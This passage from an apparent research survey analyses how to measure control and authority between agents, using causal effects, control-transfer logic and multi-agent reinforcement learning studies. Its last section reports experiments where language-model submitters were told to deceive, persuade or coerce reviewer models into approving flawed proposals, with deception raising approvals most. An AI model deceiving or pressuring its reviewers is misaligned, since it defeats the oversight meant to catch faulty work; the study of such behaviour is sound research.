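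Other assumptions are more doubtful. When the person doesn't follow the advice, the model requires their choice to be independent of its content. A language model normally reads the advice in the same text it bases its decision on, so the advice may affect that decision even when it is rejected. Reliance can also build up only if the agent remembers earlier rounds. An agent that starts each task with no memory is like Oberman's person at the start of a new session, and if it already trusts advisers at that point, ε doesn't start at 0. Finally, the adviser has to benefit from approval. If nobody trains or selects it on the other agent's ratings, it lacks the incentive to cultivate reliance that drives the example.

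### Conditions that might separate authority from influence

We could try to save the causal test by adding a condition that only agents with authority meet. One candidate is asymmetry, so that A has authority over B only if A affects B more than B affects A. De Luca uses a measure of this kind, defining the hierarchy between two agents as the difference between the weights they give each other's interests once all indirect influence is included.

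Suppose a supervisor and a worker each give half the weight to the other's aims. Because the other's aims already include some of its own, each ends up giving one third of the weight to the other's original interests. These weights are equal, so the hierarchy between them is zero, even if only the supervisor may give orders. Requiring asymmetry for control would therefore wrongly exclude a supervisor that listens to its staff. It would also wrongly include the warehouse robot that affects the robot behind it but ignores that robot.

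Asymmetry can rank agents in a circle. Suppose a planner, a worker and a tester each give half the weight to another's aims: the worker to the planner's, the tester to the worker's, and the planner to the tester's. Each ends up with a weight of 2/7 on the agent it follows directly and 1/7 on the remaining one. The planner therefore outranks the worker by 1/7, the worker outranks the tester, and the tester outranks the planner, although none of them is in charge. De Luca considers it an advantage that his measure detects hierarchy in a circle, because to an agent in a very long circle its position looks much like a place in a chain of command.

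Another condition is that the influence serves the interests of the agent exerting it. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, notes that several well-known definitions of power, including Dahl's, leave this out, and contrasts them with one by the economist Samuel Bowles. Under Bowles's definition, which appeared earlier in Bowles and Gintis (1993), *A Political and Economic Case for the Democratic Enterprise*, A has power over B if A can punish B, or threaten to, and so change B's actions in ways that further A's interests, while B can't do the same to A.

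Their main case is employment. An employer can't enforce hard work through the courts, so it pays workers more than they could expect if they lost the job, and dismisses those whose work falls short. This difference makes the threat of dismissal effective. If the employer paid only enough to make a worker indifferent between staying and leaving, dismissal would be no punishment, and the employer would have no power of this kind.

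The condition rightly excludes the robot, which threatens nobody, and a tester that only reports what it finds. But the client meets the condition. Suppose the translation agent earns 3 from each of the client's jobs and would earn 1 from other work, while the client could find an equally good translator at no cost. The client can then get faster service by threatening to leave, and the translation agent cannot threaten it in return. Bowles and Gintis would accept that this is power, since their analysis covers buyers of services in general, but it gives the client no right to direct the translation agent.

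The condition also misses some agents that do have authority. For example, engineers might appoint a scheduler that divides computing time among agents but has no stake in the result and can't punish anyone. Bowles and Gintis avoid this objection because they offer their condition only as sufficient for power, not necessary, but this means we can't use it to show that an agent lacks power. To apply the condition to AI agents, we also have to decide what counts as their interests. A planner rewarded only for accurate messages gains nothing from what its worker does, whether or not it is the worker's superior.

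Another test is how many different aims an influencer could achieve. Someone with authority can usually get different things done on different days, whereas a tester whose supervisor demands proof can get a sound version approved but not a faulty one. The measure of steering introduced earlier captures this difference, because it is the probability that the influencer gets the action they are least able to secure.

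Oberman's adviser scores fairly high on this measure. When ε has reached 0.47, it scores 0.47, because it can ensure the hard task by recommending it but can get the easy one only with probability 0.47. A safety supervisor that may block any deployment but may not order one can score lower. If its worker always obeys a block and would otherwise choose to deploy 30% of versions, the supervisor can prevent a deployment with certainty but get one only 30% of the time. Although it has real authority, it scores 0.3 because that authority covers only blocking.

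The ability to override looks more promising, because it distinguishes Aghion and Tirole's superior from the subordinate. Engineers could give both agents full information, make them prefer different projects, and see whose project is chosen. It would always be the superior's, even if the superior accepted every proposal in normal operation.

But a superior can lose something by overriding a subordinate, as in the arrangements Aghion and Tirole describe, where a subordinate starts projects without approval and the superior can stop them later. Suppose the superior loses 5 by stopping a project and gains either 3 or 10 by switching to its own favourite. It steps in only when the gain is 10, so engineers who tested only a case where the gain was 3 would wrongly conclude that it couldn't overrule the subordinate. Several superiors may also have to agree before any of them can intervene, in which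 case testing each one alone would not reveal their joint power to overrule.

The test can also identify the wrong agent, since the worker that carries out a deployment can override every other agent by refusing to deploy. We could exclude workers that merely refuse orders, but that requires knowing which agents are supposed to give orders and which are supposed to follow them, and the test was meant to establish that.

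Combining the conditions doesn't solve the problem either, because an intruder that has stolen an administrator's password can meet all four. It affects the workers without being affected by them, can shut them down if they don't serve its interests, can order whatever it likes, and can cancel anyone else's orders. The intruder and the administrator got the password in different ways, but if the workers check only the password, they respond to both in the same way, so no experiment on their responses can distinguish the intruder from the administrator.

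### Recording who holds a decision

A record of who holds each decision and who handed it over can represent that difference. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) provides a logic that could serve as such a record. A system in this logic has agents and true-or-false variables. Each variable belongs to exactly one agent, and only that agent can set it. The paper's term for this is "control", but it concerns only which agent can set a variable, whereas control in the causal sense concerns what happens to other agents' actions as a result.

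In their example, four agents share eight variables. Agent 1 holds p and q, which are both true, and agent 2 holds r, which is false. The formula

◇₁,₂ (p ∧ r ∧ ¬q)

means that agents 1 and 2, by setting their own variables while everything else stays the same, can make p and r true and q false. They can, because agent 1 leaves p alone and switches q, and agent 2 switches r. Agent 1 can't make r true by itself.

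The logic also has operations for handing over variables. In the operation 1 ⇝_p 2, agent 1 gives p to agent 2, which is possible only if agent 1 holds p. The variable keeps its value, but now only agent 2 can change it. One can combine these operations and ask what the agents could do afterwards. For instance, if agent 1 gives agent 2 either p or q, agent 2 will be able to make r true together with at least one of p and q.

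Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish *first-order control*, the ability to bring something about by setting one's own variables, from *second-order control*, the ability to change what others can bring about by giving them variables. A supervisor that hands a worker the decision whether to deploy a version is using second-order control. The handover has no immediate effect on whether the version is live, so a causal test on that outcome would miss it.

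In the tester example, the tester holds s, its report, and the supervisor holds d, the decision to approve the version. Even if changing s always changes d, the tester doesn't have the ability to approve a version under this logic. Its ability includes only what it could do by setting s with everything else unchanged, so the supervisor's reaction doesn't count. We can then represent the causal effect of s on d in a separate model and compare that model with the logic.

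This works for authority only if we use the system's rules to determine who holds each variable. Van der Hoek and colleagues treat an agent's variables as those it can set, so the intruder would hold every variable that the stolen password unlocks. If the record instead starts with the holders named in the rules and adds only permitted handovers, no sequence of handovers leads to the intruder, and we can tell that it had no right to give its orders.

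Although each variable must have a single holder, the logic can still represent joint approval. If two supervisors must both approve a version, each can hold one variable, with the version going live only when both are true. Delegation that the supervisor can withdraw is more awkward, because an agent that has given a variable away can't take it back unless the new holder returns it, but the supervisor could keep a second variable as a veto. For large systems, answering questions in the logic may take a very long time in the worst case, although van der Hoek and colleagues prove that adding handovers to their simpler starting logic does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. The logic also takes the first set of holders as given, so it can't show whether they were entitled to their variables.

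Keeping the two kinds of information separate helps with decisions about a system. In the example from Aghion and Tirole, the record would show that the superior holds the choice of project, while the causal model would show that the subordinate's proposal has an effect of 0.7 on it. If engineers thought the subordinate had too much influence, changing the record wouldn't help, because nothing in it is wrong, but they could give the superior more time to investigate. If this doubled the superior's chance of being informed to 0.6, the subordinate's proposals would settle 24% of decisions instead of 42%, or fewer if the subordinate then investigated less.

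## Control through a proxy, tested in simulation

In the planner and worker example, the planner writes to the worker directly. In many systems, one agent can affect another only through the actions of an intermediate agent, called a *proxy*. We start with direct influence between two agents, since influence through a proxy is a chain of direct influences.

### Rewarding agents for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in simple video games an extra reward for influencing each other. The reward compares how another agent is likely to act after the influencer's actual action with how it would act on average over all the actions the influencer might have taken:

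influence of k on j = D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) p(ã | s_j) ]

Here a_k and a_j are the two agents' actions, s_j is what agent j can see, and ã stands for each action k could have taken, weighted by its probability. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 if they are the same. An agent that influences several others gets the sum of the divergences for those agents.

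In the running example, the planner sends "deploy" for 60% of versions, so the worker deploys 62% on average. The influence of a "deploy" message is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.62) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.38) ≈ 0.29 bits

The influence of "hold" is about 0.53 bits, because it moves the worker further from its average. Over many versions, the planner's influence averages 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.53 ≈ 0.39 bits. This average is the *mutual information* between the messages and the worker's actions, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

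A planner that always sent "deploy" would score 0, because its average message would equal its actual one. The total effect of its message would still be 0.7, since forcing it to send "hold" would change the worker's behaviour as much as before. The measure therefore depends on both the planner's usual behaviour and the worker's response, and an agent can earn the reward only by varying what it does.

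To avoid confounding, Jaques and colleagues hold fixed everything agent j sees and remembers. In a given situation, a worker that reads the test result and ignores the planner would act the same way whatever message the planner sent, so the planner would get no reward for agreeing with the worker.

They tested the influence reward in two games, each with five agents that earn 1 for every apple they pick. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. In both games, each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to others. Groups with influence-rewarded agents eventually collected more than groups trained in the ordinary way, and more than groups whose agents could see each other's actions but had no reward for influence. The reward also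 worked when each agent predicted the others' reactions with its own model instead of reading their policies.

These experiments are old for AI research and used small neural networks as agents, but they show what the measure detects. In one game of Cleanup, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could infer from this movement that an apple was outside its own field of view, and it changed its plans. As with the warehouse robots, one agent's action gave another agent evidence, and neither had authority over the other.

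In a separate test, one agent could open a box to free another agent trapped inside, or leave it trapped and eat apples. Agents trained in the ordinary way never opened the box, but an agent rewarded for influence opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening the box greatly changes what the trapped agent does, but doesn't control which actions it takes. An agent can therefore get a high influence reward by giving another agent more freedom.

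When Jaques and colleagues let the agents send each other symbols, a speaker's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps. Agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more from the game, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers attribute this to listeners learning only from the game's rewards, which leads them to act on messages that help them and ignore the rest. An order from an authority, by contrast, is supposed to count even when following it doesn't benefit the agent that receives it. The researchers also warn that the result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, because a speaker that lies will lose its influence over time.

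### Influence on something other than actions

Several other measures capture how one agent affects another's surroundings. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) rewards an agent for visiting places where its action affects what state another agent will be in next. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much an agent can change the probabilities of what happens next in the environment by changing its policy. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence separately in each situation, because an agent can often affect a given object only some of the time.

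Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at how much one agent can affect another's long-run reward. For each situation, they compare the best and the worst that agent i's choice could do for agent j, with the other agents' current actions fixed:

impact of i on j = (max over aᵢ of Q_j) − (min over aᵢ of Q_j)

where Q_j is j's expected future reward, relative to its usual average. They then average the impact over the situations that arise. This is close to Karlsson's definition of power.

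A simulation tested the measure on three agents collecting coins on a grid. Agent 1 can penalise both other agents by taking their coins, agent 2 can penalise only agent 3, and agent 3 can penalise neither. The estimated impacts matched this pattern, although the method used no knowledge of the rules. But estimates of this kind tend to be too high for agents with no influence, because the gap between a maximum and a minimum can't be negative, so any error in the estimated rewards looks like impact.

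Impact on a worker's reward differs from control in the causal sense. A planner that can fine a worker has an impact on it, but if the worker cannot avoid the fine, the planner may not change anything the worker does. A planner can also control a worker without affecting its reward, if the worker follows the planner's messages but earns the same whatever it does.

### Adding a relay

Suppose the planner now writes to a relay agent, which writes to the worker. The relay passes on each message correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. The graph is T → M → R → W, where R is the relay's message, and the worker responds to R as it used to respond to M. It therefore deploys with probability

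- after the planner sends "deploy": 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83
- after the planner sends "hold": 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

The planner's effect on the worker is 0.83 − 0.27 = 0.56. This equals the planner's effect on the relay, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, multiplied by the relay's effect on the worker, 0.7. Each extra relay of the same kind multiplies the effect by 0.8, so with three relays it would be about 0.36.

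With a threshold, control therefore doesn't always pass along a chain of agents. Suppose a rule about hierarchy counts an effect of at least 0.6 as control. Then the planner controls the relay and the relay controls the worker, but the planner does not control the worker. Engineers could satisfy a limit on control by adding a slightly unreliable relay, although the planner would still determine most of what the worker does.

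### Direct and indirect effects

A planner may also reach a worker in more than one way. Suppose the planner posts its message on a shared board as well as sending it to the relay, and the worker looks at both:

| Planner's post | Relay's message | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| "deploy" | "deploy" | 0.9 |
| "deploy" | "hold" | 0.4 |
| "hold" | "deploy" | 0.6 |
| "hold" | "hold" | 0.2 |

If the relay makes the same mistakes as before, the worker deploys with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 when the planner chooses "deploy", and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 when it chooses "hold". The total effect is 0.61.

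The *natural direct effect* is the part that doesn't need the relay to change. We switch the post from "hold" to "deploy" but let the relay act as it would have after "hold". The worker then deploys with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the direct effect is 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.21. For the *natural indirect effect*, we leave the post at "hold" and let the relay act as it would have after "deploy". The worker then deploys with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the indirect effect is 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32. "Natural" means that the relay behaves as it would after one of the planner's messages, mistakes included, instead of sending a message we choose.

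The two effects add up to 0.53, less than the total effect of 0.61, because the worker responds more strongly when the post and the relay agree. The sum is exact if we instead measure the direct effect by starting with the planner's choice of "deploy" and taking back only the post. The chance of deployment then falls from 0.85 to 0.56, a drop of 0.29, and 0.32 + 0.29 = 0.61. So the share we assign to the relay depends partly on the order in which we make the changes.

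A *path-specific effect* extends this to any graph. We choose which arrows transmit the change in the planner's message, and every other arrow carries the value it would have had under the old message. The indirect effect above is the path-specific effect along M → R → W. Path-specific objectives, described earlier, use the same method to exclude part of an effect from an agent's reward.

### What the proxy adds

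Proxies differ in what they do with a message. Suppose one relay only repeats the planner's words. The planner's effect on the worker is then 0.7, the same as without a relay. Setting the relay's message also has an effect of 0.7, so by the basic test the relay controls the worker as much as the planner does. However, if the engineers removed the relay and let the planner write to the worker directly, the worker would behave the same way.

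Another relay, which has some discretion, always passes on "hold" but changes "deploy" to "hold" for the 30% of versions in which it finds a security problem. After the planner sends "deploy", the worker deploys with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so the planner's effect is 0.69 − 0.2 = 0.49. Setting the relay's message has an effect of 0.7, the same as for the relay that only repeats. Removing the relay distinguishes the two relays, because without this one the worker would deploy after 90% of "deploy" messages instead of 69%. The planner has no effect on versions with a security problem, just as Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has none when its superior is informed and prefers another project.

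A relay can also reinterpret its orders. Suppose it takes "deploy" to mean "install on the test servers", and the worker always obeys the relay. The planner's message determines whether the worker installs the version on the test servers or does nothing, so the total variation distance between the distributions of the worker's actions under the two messages is 1. But no message from the planner can make the worker release the version to customers. If that is one of the actions the planner might want, the planner scores 0 on the earlier measure of steering. The relay can get the worker to take any of the three actions, so it scores 1, even if the planner is formally in charge of both agents.

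### When control does not pass along the chain

Even without a threshold, the planner can control the relay and the relay can control the worker without the planner controlling the worker. Suppose the planner can mark a matter as routine or urgent, and the relay writes "hold" or "hold urgently" accordingly, so the planner determines what the relay writes. The relay can strongly affect the worker by writing "deploy" instead of "hold". But the worker deploys 20% of versions after either "hold" or "hold urgently", so the planner has no effect on it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) makes the related point that many different policies of one agent can have the same influence on another.

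Each link may also work only on versions where the other fails. Suppose the relay copies the planner's message on the 95% of versions that make routine changes, but always writes "hold" on the 5% that affect payments. The worker ignores the relay on routine versions and obeys it on payments. The planner has an average effect of 0.95 on the relay, and the relay has an average effect of 0.05 on the worker. The planner has no effect on the worker on any version, even though multiplying the two averages gives 0.0475. Multiplying worked for the noisy relay because the relay's mistakes were independent of how the worker responded.

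Checking only the average effect of each link can also miss control that exists. Suppose the planner and worker share a secret key, set by a coin toss for each version, that tells them whether to reverse the message. The planner reverses its order if the key says to, the relay copies what it receives, and the worker reverses it back. The relay's message is "deploy" half the time whatever the planner orders, and the worker deploys half the time whatever the relay's message is set to, so each link has an average effect of 0. Yet the worker always does what the planner ordered, so the planner's order has an effect of 1 on the worker.

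Testing whether a planner controls a worker through a proxy therefore requires changing what the planner does and observing the worker, not just measuring control between planner and proxy and between proxy and worker.

### Several rounds and three hypothetical worlds

Proxies are harder to analyse when the agents keep responding to each other. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each round, an AI proposes a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or substitutes another. Suppose the AI proposed treatment C and the patient died. Would proposing treatment E have saved the patient and, if so, how much of the benefit would have come through the clinician?

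With a single round, we can use a path-specific effect to measure influence through the clinician's response. We show the clinician E, but if they accept it, the patient still gets C, so any change in the outcome must come from that response.

With two rounds, the same approach lets the clinician see E in the first round, keeps the patient's treatment at C unless the clinician overrides it, and fixes the AI's second proposal at what it actually was. But suppose the clinician ignores the proposals and takes over whenever the patient's condition becomes critical. Seeing E doesn't change what the clinician does, and the patient's condition stays as it was after C, so the path-specific effect is always 0. In reality, E might have changed the patient's condition and led the clinician to take over in the second round. We could let E affect the patient as well, but then the path-specific effect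 through the clinician would also include E's medical benefits, so it could be positive even if the clinician never overrides anything.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this with three hypothetical worlds. Here is one way they might turn out for this clinician:

- In the *actual* world, the AI proposes C in both rounds, the clinician accepts both times, and the patient dies.
- In the *alternative* world, the AI proposes E first and the clinician accepts. The patient's blood pressure drops sharply, so in the second round the clinician takes over and gives drug V.
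- In the *mixed* world, the AI proposes C in both rounds, as it actually did, but the clinician does what they did in the alternative world. They accept the first proposal and give V in the second round.

If V saves the patient in the mixed world, the *agent-specific effect* through the clinician is 1. This effect excludes E's medical benefits, because the patient never gets E in the mixed world, but it includes the clinician's later reaction to those benefits, because we copied that reaction from the alternative world.

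More generally, let a be the alternative action, a* the action we compare it with, and N the group of agents whose role we want to measure. The agent-specific effect on an outcome y is

ASE = P(y | do(a*), do(I)) − P(y | do(a*))

The intervention I makes every agent in N act from then on as it would have after a, and every other agent as it would have after a*. For a particular past case, a* is what the agent actually did, and we use the record of that case to calculate the probabilities. An ordinary path-specific effect compares only two worlds, so it can't express this.

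The measure captures one agent's effect on an outcome through other agents' actions, so it does not measure control over those agents. If V were no better than C, the clinician-specific effect would be 0, even though proposing E would have completely changed what the clinician did. Triantafyllou and colleagues draw the same distinction between their work and measures like that of Jaques and colleagues, which concern the effect of one action on another.

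Under this definition, a proxy that only passes on messages gets no credit for the outcome, whether it repeats, filters or reinterprets them. Let the outcome be whether the version goes live, and let N contain only the relay. In the mixed world, the relay sends its changed message, but the worker must act as it would have after the original one. The relay-specific effect is therefore 0, even though the planner can reach the worker only through the relay. The worker-specific effect is the full 0.56.

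### Why experiments cannot settle the mixed world

In the mixed world, whether the clinician takes over depends on how the patient would have responded to E, while whether V then works depends on how the same patient responded to C. Nobody can observe both responses. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that data and a correct causal graph do not in general determine the agent-specific effect if the outcome comes more than one time step after the action. They note that experiments wouldn't solve this problem.

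To get an answer, they assume *noise monotonicity*. We put each variable's possible values in some order, such as from low to high blood pressure. They assume that, for any fixed values of the variable's direct causes, raising its background factor never moves it to an earlier value in this order. If one patient has a higher background factor for blood pressure than another, the first patient's pressure would then be at least as high as the second's after C, and also after E.

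The worker in the original example satisfies noise monotonicity, because a higher background number E makes it less likely to deploy after either message. The other possible worker does not, because it deploys after "hold" when E is above 0.8. Assuming noise monotonicity therefore gives a probability of 0.78 that a deployment depended on the planner's message, and rules out 0.89.

The data cannot test the assumption of noise monotonicity, because Triantafyllou and colleagues show how to build a noise-monotonic model that matches the observed probabilities in any system of the kind they study. The assumption limits which conclusions can be drawn about what would have happened in cases that nobody observed. It also requires the values of each variable to have an order, which may be natural for blood pressure but is less so for a choice between three drugs.

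The researchers measured how much a wrong order matters in a simulation whose true causal model they knew. Six agents move through a small network of points and try to spread themselves evenly over its three endpoints. From 500 runs in which the agents failed, they selected 854 alternative actions that would have had a good chance of changing the result. Small errors in the estimated policies did little harm. Assuming the wrong order could cause large errors, though they were fairly small when the order was exactly reversed.

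### The sepsis simulation

In each of up to twenty rounds of the sepsis simulation, the AI proposes one of eight combinations of antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A simulated clinician either accepts the proposal or chooses its own treatment. The researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities, so that it overestimated antibiotics and underestimated the blood pressure drugs, which gave the clinician a reason to disagree. A trust level sets how often the clinician accepts proposals, whatever the patient's state. Treatment counts as a success if the patient survives all twenty rounds or leaves hospital early.

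Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 failed treatments at each trust level and examined the actions that the AI or the clinician could have taken instead. They kept the alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8, a total of 9,197 across all trust levels.

At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions in this group also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. These alternatives would have helped largely by leading the clinician to act differently, but someone who looked only at the total effect might blame the AI for proposing a bad treatment.

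These figures come from failed treatments and from actions chosen for their large effects, so they don't measure how often an ordinary proposal works through the clinician. The simulated clinician is also much simpler than a real one. The researchers knew the simulator's probabilities but not its underlying causal functions, so they had to assume an order for each variable. They repeated the analysis with five randomly chosen sets of orders and found similar patterns.

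The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every proposal. The path-specific effect was still positive at that point, which supports the case for the new measure. But the clinician has the final say at every trust level, even when the clinician-specific effect is 0. As with the supervisor that never uses its veto, the new measure shows how much the clinician's decisions affect the result and doesn't detect an unused right to override.

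### Dividing an effect among several agents

In a later paper, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action between the agents and the environment. They first work out the effect through all the agents' later actions. Then they start from the alternative world, keep those later actions, and undo the action's own effect on the environment. The change in the outcome is the *reverse state-specific effect*, and they prove that

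total effect = effect through all agents − reverse state-specific effect

The shared-board example works the same way. The effect through the relay was 0.32, taking back the post changed the chance of deployment by −0.29, and 0.32 − (−0.29) = 0.61.

In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI's proposal at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the proposal and given a blood pressure drug instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of that 0.82, about 0.374 would have come through what the AI and the clinician did afterwards, and about 0.446 through the patient's condition.

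The paper uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician. To calculate it, we add the agents' changed actions one agent at a time, record how much each adds to the effect, and average over every order of adding them. Suppose neither the AI's changed actions nor the clinician's would have any effect alone, but together they would raise the chance of success by 0.4. The separate agent-specific effects are both 0, while the Shapley value gives each agent 0.2. In a new set of 8,728 alternative actions from the sepsis simulation, the separate effects differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%, whereas the Shapley values always added up to it. The clinician's share again fell to 0 as trust rose.

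Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these shares to assign blame. In the case above, we might not expect the clinician to foresee how the AI would react to an override. Leaving out the AI's share would then give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for accepting the proposal. This is a judgement about what the clinician should have known, as in Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame, and we have to make it separately from the calculation.

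In a second simulation in the paper, a planner built on the language model Llama 2 has something like authority over two actors, which it instructs to pick up coloured objects and deliver them. The researchers made one actor disobey an instruction to pick up a pink object and take a green one instead. The planner noticed and told the actor to go to the green delivery point, and it did. This actor accounted for 100% of the part of the effect that passed through agents. The other actor accounted for none of it because it didn't respond to the change. The planner did respond, but it also accounted for none because it can affect the environment only through the actors.

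The researchers then changed the planner's instruction from pink to green without intervening on the actor. The actor obeyed, and the total effect on the reward was the same as when they had changed the actor's choice directly, but all of it now passed through the actor's response. So the planner's order has a clear effect when we intervene on it, but the planner receives no share of an effect when its order is an intermediate step. If we used these shares to find the agent in charge, we would choose the actor, which carries out the instructions. The total effect of the planner's order is a better guide, and the planner's place in the system's design is better still.

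### What the simulator supplies

Jaques and colleagues can rule out hidden common causes in these simulations because they built the agents, know all their inputs and can store the values at every step. In a working system, a file that both the planner and the worker read might be a hidden common cause if nobody included it in the graph.

Simulated agents can also act in situations that never arose. The sepsis researchers estimated each effect from 100 hypothetical continuations, each of which required finding out what both agents would do. A human doctor couldn't treat the same patient a hundred times without remembering the earlier attempts. Engineers can rerun a language-model agent this way if they can restore everything it had read and stored, but it takes time. In the simulation with the two actors, running the language model took more than 90% of the time needed for each continuation.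 Exact Shapley values also require a number of calculations that grows exponentially with the number of agents, although approximate methods need far fewer.

Even with a perfect copy of the agents, the environment would still have to be modelled. Suppose a company saves the state of its planner, relay and worker, and reruns them with a different message from the planner. It can measure how the worker's actions change on average without knowing anything about its customers. But to find out whether the planner's original message caused the company to lose a particular customer through the relay's and worker's actions, it also has to know how that customer would have responded if the worker had acted as it did in the rerun.

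## Experiments on language-model agents

To measure how far one language-model agent controls another, researchers can give the first agent one of two instructions and record what the second agent does. If they assign the instructions at random, the tasks and agents cannot differ systematically between the two groups of runs. The total effect of the instruction is then the difference between the groups in how often the second agent takes a given action.

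With software, researchers can also start each run from the same state and use each instruction equally often. They still need many runs because a language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same starting point can lead to different conversations.

Changing an instruction is a policy-level intervention, and an unannounced one if the second agent can't see the first agent's instructions.

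### Submitters and reviewers

Smith and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in five settings. In three of them, one agent submits a proposal and a second agent, the reviewer, has the authority to approve or reject it. The proposals are a new feature that breaks data-protection rules, a software release with a hidden flaw, and a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. The reviewer has a written standard to check each proposal against, and each proposal contains something that should lead the reviewer to reject it.

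Six models acted as submitters: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers tried all 18 submitter-reviewer pairs on six proposals. They ran each instruction 100 times for every combination of pair and proposal, or 10,800 times in total.

The baseline instruction tells the submitter to present the proposal neutrally and accept the reviewer's decision. The other three tell it to get the proposal approved by persuasion, by deception or by coercion, which here means threatening or imposing costs. In baseline runs, reviewers approved about 8% of proposals. The other instructions changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

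| Instruction | Data-protection review | Code review | Methodology review | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | +36.94 | +31.39 | +13.61 | +31.20 |
| Persuade | +16.17 | +27.39 | +10.39 | +18.94 |
| Coerce | −0.65 | +13.86 | +8.56 | +5.72 |

Three of the six proposals were about data protection, so that setting accounts for half of the combined figures, which is one reason the combined effect of coercion is so small.

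The effect also varied widely around these averages, depending on the reviewer. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to deceive in the data-protection setting, approvals rose by 85 percentage points with Gemma as the reviewer but fell by 10 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. As in the planner and worker example, the effect depends on the policy of the agent that receives the messages. Estimates for single pairs are less precise than the averages. With this many runs, the researchers could reliably detect an effect for one pair in one setting only if it was at least 13 to 25 points.

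The baseline runs also show that replacing the submitter can change some reviewers' decisions, even when nobody has told the submitter to influence them. All the submitters had the same neutral instruction, but Gemma approved 9.2% of proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18.7% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini approved between 2.0% and 4.2% depending on the submitter, a range that chance could explain.

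### What the instruction changes

The instructed runs also gave the reviewer up to four chances to approve, because they continued after a rejection. The baseline runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

Suppose a reviewer ignores everything the submitter says and has an independent 8% chance of approving each time it decides. It would approve at least once in four decisions with probability 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. The instruction would appear to raise the approval rate by 20 points, from 8% to about 28%, although the submitter had no influence.

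The real bias is probably much smaller, because a reviewer that rereads the same documents will usually reach the same decision. In the data-protection setting, submitters told to coerce also gave reviewers these extra chances, and approvals didn't rise. However, coercion might have made some reviewers less willing to approve, which would have hidden an increase. A better baseline would let the submitter repeat its request neutrally, up to the same limit.

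The instructions also didn't cleanly separate the three kinds of influence. The instruction to persuade prohibited invented facts, but 57% of the runs that used it contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The 18.94 points are therefore the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not of honest persuasion.

### Influence between peers

In a fourth setting, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for two people, neither of whom has authority over the other. Exactly one free hour suits both people. An assistant scores 1 for getting its own person's preferred hour, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad one or no meeting.

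| Instruction to the first assistant | Preferred hour | Acceptable hour | Bad hour or no meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 0.511 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 0.506 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Judging by the average score, the instruction to persuade did almost nothing, because the assistant's gains and losses cancelled. The total variation distance between the baseline and persuasion outcomes shows how much really changed:

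½ (|0.363 − 0.027| + |0.287 − 0.968| + |0.350 − 0.005|) ≈ 0.68

However, much of this change came from the first assistant's own behaviour, since it was instructed to hold out for the preferred hour. When the other assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first assistant had a large effect on the outcome but little on what Claude offered. Claude offered an hour that suited both people in 94% of persuasion runs and 100% of baseline runs, yet 62% of persuasion runs ended without a meeting, compared with none of the baseline runs. GPT-5.4 mini's behaviour changed much more. It offered an hour that suited both people in only 37% of persuasion runs, down from 91%, and agreed to the first assistant's preferred hour in 62%, up from 8%.

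The coercion row isn't directly comparable with the others because a set-up mistake stopped its runs after eight messages instead of twelve. Every failure to agree came in a run that reached this limit, so Smith and colleagues treat the rise in the average score as a minimum.

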